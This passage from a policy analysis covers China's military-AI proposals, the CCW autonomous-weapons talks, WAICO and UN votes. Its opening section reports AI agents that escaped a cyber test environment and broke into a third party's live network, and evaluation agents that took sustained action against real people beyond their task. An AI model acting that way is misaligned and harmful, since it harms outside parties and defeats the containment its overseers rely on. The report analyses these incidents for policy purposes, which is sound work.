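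The institute thinks its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, for example, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention.

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI found new vulnerabilities during a cyber test, escaped the test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is better evidence than capability alone that agents will leave their target. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats it as proof that AI can carry out a complete attack in the real world. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that wants the United States to speed up work on AI for cyber attack and defence, so it has reason to stress the capability. For an armed force, it is more troubling that the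 victim was a third party outside the test.

The AI Security Institute reported a similar problem in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Agents in one of its own evaluations took sustained action against real people that went beyond their assigned task. The institute paused its riskiest tests, then restricted internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work. A military operator would find those precautions harder to copy, because an agent attacking a foreign network needs outside access and may have to work where its operators can't watch every step.

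None of these incidents was a military operation, and armed forces may control their agents more tightly than testers did. But a government that found a foreign AI agent in its power grid or warning network would have no quick way to tell that the agent had entered by mistake. It would have to decide how to respond before it finished investigating, and the country responsible might not yet know that anything had gone wrong.

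## What rules does China want, and why?

China had been proposing rules for military AI for almost ten years before Dong asked other countries to help write some. It has asked for a ban on one extreme kind of autonomous weapon and, for everything else, broad principles that each government would apply to its own forces. It has also objected to limits on technology exports in several of the documents that contain these proposals.

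### The proposals from 2016 to 2025

China made its early proposals under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. In December 2016 it supported adding a legally binding protocol to the convention on the use of these weapons. Its next paper, in April 2018, did not repeat that support and mentioned only "full consideration" of how general legal norms apply, according to Lawfare, an American website on national security law. The 2018 paper also introduced a five-part definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, which China reused in 2022.

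A few days after the 2018 paper, China's delegates moved back towards a ban. On 13 April they said they wanted to negotiate a protocol against using fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). Countries could still have developed and stockpiled the weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, which a ban on use alone would have allowed.

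In December 2021 China widened its focus from autonomous weapons to military AI as a whole. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), asked countries, especially major ones, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. It also asked them to avoid using immature technologies that could have serious consequences, to restrict the military use of AI data and to train operators. The paper proposed no bans, and its most concrete request was to keep weapon systems under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time.

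In a 2022 paper to the CCW, China again suggested a binding ban on some autonomous weapons, this time a category it called "unacceptable". In October 2023 Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a general statement about AI. In it, China asked all countries, especially major ones, to be "prudent and responsible" in developing and using military AI.

In April 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated most of the 2021 principles in a submission to the UN, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). It also proposed a system for testing and assessing AI according to the risk of each use. This could be useful, since software that schedules lorry repairs needs much less testing than software that recommends targets. But the ministry did not say who would run the tests or see the results, and it wanted each country to write its domestic rules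 according to its own "national conditions".

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper from China's State Council Information Office in November 2025, has a short section on military AI. It mentions drone swarms, intelligent weapon platforms and "AI-assisted systems" in recent wars, so it clearly covers more than autonomous weapons. It says that people must bear ultimate responsibility, and calls for an international mechanism open to all countries. It also says that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" and, in the same sentence, that it "advances its military intelligence", which here almost certainly means bringing AI into the armed forces rather than spying.

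In its 2021 and 2022 papers, China demanded that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time. Neither the April 2025 submission nor the white paper's section on military AI repeats that demand or the ban on "unacceptable" weapons. The drafters may only have wanted something short and general, and China has not publicly withdrawn either idea. Still, the 2025 texts contain almost nothing that an engineer could test a weapon against.

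### "Unacceptable" and "acceptable" weapons

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) contains its most precise proposal. It would ban unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has these features:

1. **Lethality:** it carries a payload big enough to kill.
2. **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
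3. **Impossibility of termination:** once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution:** it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The ban appears to cover only weapons with all five characteristics, though the wording leaves a little doubt because China introduced the list with "should include but not limited to". The next paragraph of the paper applies the ban to weapons with "all of the five characteristics", and Chinese delegates confirmed this reading in Geneva in July 2022. *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2022) reports that when Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality, the delegates insisted that all five characteristics belonged together and nobody could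 single one out. Acheson works for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns against these weapons.

The Chinese delegates' answer does not address Canada's worry that countries could keep making and using "non-lethal" autonomous weapons. If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, it does not cover a weapon without a lethal payload, even one with the other four features.

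Under China's proposal, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but must always stay under human control. People must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the laws of war, which require forces to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions. Each government would choose its own measures for keeping acceptable weapons safe.

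The two categories leave a large gap between them. Five yes-or-no features allow 32 combinations, and the ban covers only one. The paper has no rule, for example, for a weapon that attacks only tanks but that nobody can stop after launch. Such a weapon isn't unacceptable, because it doesn't kill regardless of target, but it isn't acceptable either, because people can't suspend it.

### Testing the definition on a loitering munition

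A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. One such munition might search for enemy radars and pick its own target while an operator watches and can call it back. If the same munition had no radio link, nobody could recall it.

| Feature | With recall | Without a radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Arguably not, because the operator can intervene | Yes, after launch |
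| Impossibility of termination | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, it looks for radars | No, it looks for radars |
| Evolution | No, its software is fixed | No, its software is fixed |
| Would China's ban cover it? | No | No |

The recallable munition has one of the five features, or two if letting it pick the target counts as full autonomy. It is probably acceptable if it complies with the laws of war. The version without a radio link has three, still too few for the ban to apply. Software that learns in flight would add a fourth, but the ban still wouldn't cover the munition as long as it kept searching for radars.

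A high error rate might not change this. If a munition searching for missile launchers hit lorries nine times out of ten, using it near civilians could well be illegal. But it would not be attacking "regardless" of targets in the sense of China's fourth feature, because its makers designed it to look for launchers.

The recall button also protects people less than it seems to. It works only while the radio link does, and armed forces routinely jam each other's signals. The operator must also notice a mistake in time. Someone watching 20 munitions on one screen may have the authority to stop any of them but little chance of stopping the right one in the last ten seconds of its dive. China's test is whether people can suspend the weapon, and it doesn't require that they have enough time or attention to do so.

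This is why critics think the definition would restrict so little. Lawfare called the 2018 version very narrow. An army would also lose little by giving up a weapon with all five features, because a commander could not aim it, stop it or predict what it would do next, and it might attack the commander's own troops. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would add little protection against them. Canada made a similar point in 2022 about a European proposal, arguing that countries are already obliged not to use weapons that cannot comply with the law.

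The ban would still have some value. A treaty could forbid countries to develop or own such weapons as well as use them, and self-learning swarms may seem less far-fetched in ten years than they did in 2022. Most governments in the 2022 talks also wanted some version of the same two-part approach, though the proposals differed in how much they would ban. Seven European countries, including France and Germany, proposed to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. That test is fairly narrow too, since a commander who launches the radar-hunter without a radio link could claim to be the chain of command, but a weapon would not need to be indiscriminate or self-learning to be banned under it.

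### China's reasons for a narrow ban

China gave several reasons in the 2022 paper. The technology has civilian as well as military uses, so a broad discussion would raise more objections and make any agreement harder to reach. The CCW was never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons. Autonomy in one part of an attack does not necessarily make the attack indiscriminate, so a general ban could take away legitimate means of defence. China also openly described autonomy's military appeal, writing that it lets weapons depend less on people, adapt to a changing battlefield and survive there.

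It suggested the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a model. That protocol bans laser weapons designed specifically to blind people permanently, but lets armed forces use lasers to measure distance or guide bombs. Governments agreed on it partly because it was so narrow. China could reasonably argue that a narrow ban that major armies accept is better than a broad one that they ignore.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because blinding lasers were real weapons that armies might otherwise have bought, while it is much harder to imagine an army wanting a weapon with all five features China lists.

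China's account of how an attack works is also inconsistent. In one paragraph, China said reconnaissance drones were outside the "killing chain" and therefore raised no humanitarian concern. Two paragraphs later, it listed observation as the first link in that chain. This matters because software that helps choose targets can contribute to a wrong strike, as it did in Minab, according to press accounts. China's definition covers only weapon platforms with a lethal payload, so it excludes decision-support systems like Maven. The broader principles of 2021 and 2025 do cover such systems, but they are voluntary and very general.

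### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi spoke at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai that he had not attended in person before. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also wanted governments to keep improving measures to "forestall loss of control".

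Xi's speech did not mention armed forces or weapons. His demand for human control was about AI in general, so it would be wrong to quote it as a limit on the PLA. Xi also warned against *lanyong*, the misuse of AI, and two months later Dong used the same word in his speech with "militarised" in front of it. This suggests Dong's speechwriters were applying the leader's general line to their own field, which is ordinary practice in Chinese government.

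Unlike the earlier documents, Xi's speech addressed the risk of AI itself going wrong. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, wrote that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Her comment appeared in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of several specialists on the speech, published by Stanford's DigiChina project. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which may mean he was thinking of flaws in the models as well as people misusing them.

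A Xinhua commentary published on the PLA's website two days after the speech suggests a less dramatic reading. It explained the dangers mainly as biased algorithms, people trapped in information bubbles, and data abuse. It also mentioned the danger of AI getting out of control and harming human welfare, but gave no example of how that might happen.

Xi spent much of the rest of the speech offering help to developing countries. He promised 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres with six regional groupings, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system. He made no comparable offer on safety, such as sharing test results or accident reports.

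### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi also announced a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Representatives of 29 countries had signed its founding agreement in Shanghai the day before. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 12 Asian and 10 African countries. The United States, Japan, South Korea, India and every member of the European Union stayed out (*WAICO emerges*, Hárs, 2026). Hárs, a Hungarian legal scholar, thought ten African members was surprisingly few, given China's influence on the continent.

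Eight more countries signed at the end of July, among them Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November China was counting 38 founding members. (The total works if the original 29 did not include China itself, as the Associated Press's account implies. Xinhua's account implies that they did, which would leave one later signature unexplained.)

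The agreement establishing WAICO takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature ratified it in November, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post that relays a foreign ministry briefing. The ministry's spokesperson described China as taking the lead in ratifying, so WAICO may still have needed two more ratifications to exist legally.

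Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, points out that Article 3 of the agreement expressly confines WAICO to civilian AI (Magliveras, 2026). The organisation therefore cannot host the security dialogues that Dong proposed unless its members change the agreement or ignore it. It could still affect armed forces indirectly. For example, if members agreed on a method for testing AI models, their armed forces might use it on military versions of the same models.

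WAICO's powers are modest even for civilian AI. Its job is to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, help members build skills, coordinate rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source work. Magliveras describes no power to inspect or punish anyone. He thinks WAICO might eventually produce binding principles, which the UN would then find hard to ignore, but the agreement does not require WAICO to produce them.

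A Council of all members makes WAICO's decisions. It must first seek consensus, but can then decide by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes, less than half the membership, could carry a decision. Abstentions would lower that number further. Magliveras worries more about the early period, when WAICO could begin with only three members and two of them would form a quorum. China would then be running something close to a bilateral arrangement.

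Members' contributions will fund the project, and the Council can also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments. China is the host and, by most accounts, the main force behind the project, so it will probably have much more influence than its single vote gives it.

### The UN as the main channel

Chinese officials regularly call the UN the main channel for governing AI. In its *Working paper* (2025), China told the other CCW parties in November 2025 that their convention was "the most appropriate forum" for discussing autonomous weapons, and asked them to keep to consensus. China has also objected to rules that a few governments write among themselves. It warned in the white paper that "certain country blocs" cannot replace universal norms with their own. In 2024 it declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Seoul, as AFP reported in *China refuses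 to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

A good argument for this position is that rules on military AI that leave out China, Russia or most of the developing world would not bind many of the armies that matter. Poorer countries are also more likely to accept rules they helped write.

The position is also convenient for China, which has a veto in the Security Council and courts many of the developing countries that sit in the General Assembly. Both bodies have taken up military AI since 2023, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The Assembly can pass a resolution over a minority's objections, but China named the CCW as the best place to discuss autonomous weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so other countries can't outvote China there, and a single government can hold up everyone else, as Russia did in March 2022 when it stopped a session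 on autonomous weapons from meeting formally.

WAICO fits awkwardly with all this because it operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) pointed out. Chen Zhimin, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, addressed the problem in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, in August 2026. He wrote that the UN remains the main channel and that WAICO will be a useful supplement to its work. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Hárs thought that Guterres had avoided an explicit endorsement, and his phrase does not commit the UN to anything.

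### The objection to "overstretching" national security

In Shanghai, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". China made the same complaint in the 2021 position paper and, using the word "overextending", in the 2025 white paper. Today the complaint is aimed mainly at American export controls, which stop China from buying the most advanced chips for training and running AI. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) also mentions Xi's remark alongside American-led restrictions on technology. But the 2021 paper predates the broad American chip controls of October 2022, so China must originally have had earlier measures in mind, such as those against the telecoms company Huawei.

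China argues that AI is a general technology and that countries have a right to develop it for peaceful purposes. On this view, a government that blocks chips because they might help an army also keeps them from hospitals and universities. The United States answers that the same chip can serve military and civilian uses, and that nobody outside China can check how it is being used. China itself describes the technology as "dual-use", which supports the first point.

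The objection matters for Dong's appeal because it appears in China's papers on *military* AI. A government that accepted all of their proposals would be agreeing to remove "man-made barriers" to technology as well as to keep weapons under human control. The United States is very unlikely to agree to remove the barriers, and China has not said whether it would accept an agreement on human control alone.

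### Why China makes these proposals

Some observers think Chinese leaders are increasingly worried about accidents. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, wrote in the DigiChina forum that Beijing treated the safety of advanced models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind. She sees a "subtle but meaningful" change now that those models are approaching the frontier, and cited the prominence Xi gave the risks in his speech, but she did not claim to know whether the change was sincere. Arcesati was more cautious, noting that "controllability" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. She doubted that Xi's speech showed concern about AI pursuing goals of its own.

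Xie Siqiang's commentary in the *PLA Daily*, published on the eve of Dong's speech, is the best public evidence of such worry inside the military. Unlike anything in Xi's speech, his warnings about biased data and runaway autonomous systems are specific to war. He also wrote that each candid exchange reduces the risk of misjudgement and that each added layer of rules makes everyone safer. Western researchers who want the two armed forces to talk make a similar argument.

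But most of the article promotes China's record. Xie praised the 2023 initiative as practical and ready to implement, and listed the proposal for WAICO among China's contributions, although WAICO cannot deal with the military dangers he had just described. He did not mention the five features or any system that the PLA uses. The Red Cross official he quoted called for a *binding* mechanism, but Xie himself asked for "effective" international rules and for support for the UN as the main channel. An article in the PLA's own newspaper shows that officers are allowed to discuss these dangers in public, but it does not show how much the dangers influence what the PLA buys.

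Another explanation is that China wants the support of developing countries, and the status that comes with it. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, described WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and a way to draw the Global South towards Chinese technology. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thought that China was openly seeking support outside the West, and that its offers would matter to countries without leading AI companies of their own. *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, published by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, made a similar argument about the 2021 paper, concluding that Beijing wanted to look like a responsible international actor.

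Chen Zhimin gives a friendlier version of this account. He says China put the right to develop and benefit from AI on the agenda because poorer countries need it and existing institutions neglect them. He also says China should make its ideas about governance more appealing abroad. He works at a research centre for Xi's political thought, so his article is mainly evidence of the approved explanation. But he and the Western analysts both describe an effort to win over developing countries, and they disagree mostly about whether it is generous.

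The least charitable explanation is that China wants to slow its rivals. In 2018 Lawfare raised the possibility that Beijing hoped to hold back other countries' efforts "without restraining its own development of new capabilities". George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told the Associated Press in 2026 that WAICO was China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains, and that China "will not let America be the monopoly of AI technology". His comments describe a motive for catching up with the United States rather than slowing it down.

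The record fits the suspicious account rather badly. A ban on weapons with all five features would not stop any known American programme. In the week of Dong's speech, Beijing also rejected American calls to slow AI development. A general slowdown might have helped China catch up, though it might also have left China permanently second, so this isn't conclusive. The 2018 proposal to ban the use of such weapons but allow their development fits better, because China could have embarrassed the American armed forces while building the same weapons itself. The request that major powers give up "absolute military advantage" also fits better, because the leading power would have to give up the most.

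China's wish for support from developing countries explains the most about its position, including the training places, the preference for forums where every country has a seat, and a new organisation that does not cover military uses. A government can sincerely worry about accidents and also welcome the support it gains by saying so, and the foreign ministry and the PLA may have different motives.

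Some future evidence would help distinguish these accounts. If Chinese leaders are mainly afraid of accidents, they should take precautions even when no foreign audience is watching. For example, the PLA might set strict limits on its target-selection software, or China might quietly agree to an incident channel through which governments tell each other about dangerous AI events. Schaefer expects stricter testing of Chinese models before release. That would be a sign of real concern about civilian AI, but only weak evidence about the PLA.

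If support abroad matters most, China will probably keep focusing on conferences, training and new WAICO members, and show little interest in unpublicized technical talks. If it mainly wants to slow the United States, its proposals will probably become strict where American forces lead and lenient where Chinese forces do. Offering China a rule that restricts both armies, such as a minimum time for a person to review each target that software recommends, would be a useful test. None of the proposals China made between 2016 and 2025 contains a limit that specific.

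## What international rules on military AI exist, and who accepts them?

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. Attacks that use it fall under the ordinary laws of war, which bind China and the United States but leave important questions about software unanswered. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, and since 2023 they have written several voluntary texts on military AI in general. In November 2026, governments at the Geneva talks agreed to continue them until 2028.

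### The laws of war

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, impose three main duties on an armed force choosing a target. It must distinguish between military and civilian targets (*distinction*), keep expected civilian harm in proportion to military gain (*proportionality*), and take *precautions*. The last duty requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to call off the attack if it turns out not to be.

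Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out these duties most fully. It has more than 170 parties, including China, which joined in 1983. The United States signed but never ratified it, and neither Israel nor Iran is a party. The protocol therefore did not apply as a treaty to the strike on the school in Minab. The three duties still applied because they are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The United States accepts this, though it disputes some of the protocol's details.

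Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon, or adopts a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This review duty binds China but not the United States, which has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. Neither country has to show its reviews to anyone, and China publishes very little about how it carries them out. A Chinese promise to review AI weapons would add nothing to China's legal duties, although publishing the method would be new.

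These rules clearly apply to AI, since they govern attacks whatever tools the attacker uses. But they were written for people making judgements, and software raises at least four problems.

The first is how to treat doubt about a target. Under the protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a school or a house is being used for military purposes must presume that it isn't. The Pentagon added a broadly similar presumption to its manual on the law of war in 2023. Neither text defines how much doubt triggers the presumption, so a programmer who has to set a numerical threshold can't take it from the law. In the earlier illustration of a target recogniser, about 9% of alarms were right when real targets were rare and about 92% when they were common. Nobody could lawfully strike on a 9% chance alone. At 92%, whether a strike was lawful would depend on what else the commander knew and could find out.

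Speed makes the word "feasible" hard to apply. A patrol under fire may have seconds to check a target, while a headquarters planning the first day of a war usually has much longer. A headquarters that uses AI to strike 1,000 targets in a day has created much of its own time pressure. There is a good argument that planners must choose a pace at which they can still verify targets, but the protocol does not explicitly require this.

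Proportionality is hard to judge when a weapon may attack long after launch. The commander using the radar-hunting munition from the discussion of China's proposals weighs the likely civilian harm at launch, but the munition may attack two hours later, after a bus has parked beside the radar. The commander can limit the area and flight time so that the original judgement stays valid, or ensure that someone can recall the munition. Existing law implies that one of these is necessary but doesn't specify which, or how strict the limit should be.

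Weapon reviews are also hard to apply to software. Unlike a shell, a target recogniser can change after its review, because a supplier can retrain it overnight, and it is unclear how big a change requires a new review. Decision-support systems are harder still, because a government can argue that software that only recommends targets is not a weapon or a means of warfare and therefore needs no Article 36 review. Maven would be an obvious case for such a dispute.

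(There is also the question of who answers for a mistake. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an error that passes through an old database, a program and a hurried officer may leave no individual guilty. The state that carried out the strike can still be responsible.)

Supporters of a treaty point to these gaps. Opponents reply that states should apply existing law better before writing more, and that new restrictions could block systems that make fewer mistakes than people. Better reviews would help even without a treaty, but governments could still settle the questions about thresholds and time limits differently and in secret.

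### The Geneva talks and their draft

The main treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties, including China, the United States and Russia. Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a formal group of government experts has met since 2017. In 2023 the parties told the group to work out the elements of an "instrument" and report to a review conference in 2026. They did not specify what kind of instrument, which let every government take part without conceding that the result would be a treaty.

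The 2025 versions of the group's working draft, known as the rolling text, cover weapon systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without an operator intervening in those tasks. They would prohibit systems that nobody can use lawfully, for instance because their effects can't be limited to military targets. Other autonomous weapons would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Armed forces would provide this through limits on the type of target and the area, duration and scale of an attack, and through testing and training.

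This differs a lot from China's proposed ban, which applies only to weapons with all five of its "unacceptable" features. Under the rolling text, a commander could probably still use the radar-hunting munition without a radio link, but only within limits. A 20-minute search of a small area around a known air-defence site might be acceptable, but a six-hour search over a busy port would not be, because civilian ships carry radars too.

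Like China's definition, the draft leaves out decision-support systems such as Maven if a person approves each attack.

The two-part approach has wide support. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* refers to the secretary-general's call for a binding instrument along these lines. By September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the rolling text.

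The CCW's consensus rule is the obstacle to a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, because any one of the 128 parties can block one. At the midpoint of the 2026 review conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put support for binding rules at roughly three-quarters of the number of CCW parties. A two-thirds vote would require only 86 parties.

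Requiring consensus keeps the largest arms producers in the talks, but it gives a government that wants no rules little reason to compromise. The CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). That count must leave out a 2003 protocol that mostly concerns clearing unexploded munitions.

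The expert group finished its work on 5 September 2026, eleven days before Dong's speech. A day earlier, Le Poidevin (2026) had reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian opposition put agreement in doubt. The group still agreed on a text that included a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. An AFP report published by Citizen Digital, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, though campaign groups were already accusing leading countries of stalling.

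### What happened at the review conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters story published that morning, reported that the United States and Russia were expected to resist negotiations on binding rules. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted the parties to negotiate a treaty within a year. A larger group would have accepted a binding protocol by 2028.

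*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but his description of the successive drafts is specific and consistent with the news agencies' reports.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, the key words of the proposal to negotiate a protocol were in square brackets, which mark text that parties have not agreed on. One suggested replacement for "negotiate" was "consider and formulate". According to another sentence, the protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

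On Friday the negotiators tried a "framework protocol", which according to Løvold nobody seemed to understand. Overnight, treaty supporters gave up more ground. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, and later that presumption was dropped. At about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

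The conference then agreed to draw up an instrument by consensus, with a target date of 2028. Reuters reported in *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (Chronicle.lu, 2026) that the deal left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

The United States' share of the blame is less clear than Løvold's headline suggests. Reuters lists it with Russia and Israel among the arms producers that opposed binding rules, and Løvold describes both Washington and Moscow weakening the text. But in his account of the last few hours, the objections that removed "negotiate" came from Russia, whose chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Under consensus, a government that dislikes a text can stay quiet while another blocks it, so the final objection doesn't show how many other governments welcomed it.

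Neither news agency names China among the states that weakened the text, and Løvold doesn't either. That is slightly to China's credit, but it doesn't show that China would have accepted a binding protocol that limited its own weapons.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The result was a failure compared with what most countries wanted, but a small advance on the 2023 mandate, because the parties are now supposed to produce an instrument rather than a list of its possible elements. Any party can still object in 2028, including to the word "binding".

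Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should consider a process outside the CCW. Precedents for this have had mixed results. Groups of willing states wrote the bans on anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) outside the CCW, but China, Russia and the United States joined neither. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed it but has never ratified it.

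China could still join a treaty later, even if large powers objected when it was made. In the meantime, the treaty would probably have less effect on the weapons, and a state at war may leave it. Several European countries have moved to quit the landmine treaty since 2025.

### Votes in the UN General Assembly

A General Assembly resolution is a recommendation and doesn't bind states. It passes by majority vote, though, so governments have to take a position, which they can avoid doing in Geneva, where decisions require consensus. States normally vote on each text twice, first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. The totals below are from the full Assembly.

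| Year and subject | For–against–abstaining | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, autonomous weapons | 152–4–11 | Abstained | For | Against |
| 2024, autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 | Abstained | For | Against |
| 2025, autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against | Against |
| 2024, military AI | 159–2–5 | For | For | Against |
| 2025, military AI | 167–5–5 | Almost certainly for | Against | Against |
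| 2025, AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Not against | Against | Against |

The resolutions on autonomous weapons have become somewhat more demanding. The first mostly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views and report on them, as the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) describes. By 2025 the Assembly was calling on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

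China abstained each time the UN General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons from 2023 to 2025. India, Israel, Iran, Poland and Ukraine were among the others that abstained in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). Abstaining is consistent with China's stated position, since it says it favours a ban on some autonomous weapons but wants the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to handle it. It is harder to reconcile with China's claim that the UN should be the main channel for AI rules, because the Assembly is the UN body in which developing countries have the most votes.

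The United States changed its vote from yes to no after President Trump returned to office in 2025, partly because his administration dislikes international rules on AI in general. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The change extends beyond AI. On 1 December 2025, the day of the three AI votes, the United States also opposed a resolution against an arms race in space, which passed 177–2, and another on openness about space activities, which passed 173–3.

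In the First Committee in autumn 2026, the year's resolution on autonomous weapons won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more than at the same stage in 2025, when Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* recorded 156. The total doesn't show whether Beijing or Washington changed its vote. The increase may reflect little more than which states were present, since support rose by eight between the committee and the full Assembly in 2025.

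The Netherlands and South Korea sponsor a separate resolution on military AI as a whole, including decision-support systems. In 2025 it set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026, open to all states and to companies, scholars and the Red Cross. China is not listed as opposing or abstaining, and it rarely misses such votes, so it almost certainly voted yes. This UN text is the closest to Dong's request for dialogue and shared experience, and it requires equally little of armed forces.

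Russia voted no in the committee. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), a machine transcript, its delegate objected that the resolution promoted an exclusively Western idea of "responsible use", with criteria unknown to humanitarian law, and exaggerated the risks. He argued that AI in weapons could reduce errors and miscalculation, and that the UN Disarmament Commission could host the same discussion at no extra cost. The cost objection is hard to take seriously, because the secretariat's estimates for the three-day meeting add up to about $77,600. The objection about vague criteria is stronger, because a term like "trustworthy" is difficult to enforce.

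Iran abstained, arguing that it was premature to claim that humanitarian law fully applies to AI. That argument is weak, and four months later Iran would need the same law to condemn the strike on Minab.

The 2025 resolution on nuclear weapons demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. Nine states opposed it, among them the United States, Russia, Britain and France. China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that didn't vote against it, and may have been among the 44 abstainers, whom the UN's summary does not name. The American, British and French votes are surprising because all three governments have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have objected to the resolution's scope. A communications network or a warning radar contains many automatic functions,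 and demanding human control over all of them goes much further than promising that a person will decide whether to launch. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* called this resolution and the one on military AI pioneering efforts to understand what the technology will do.

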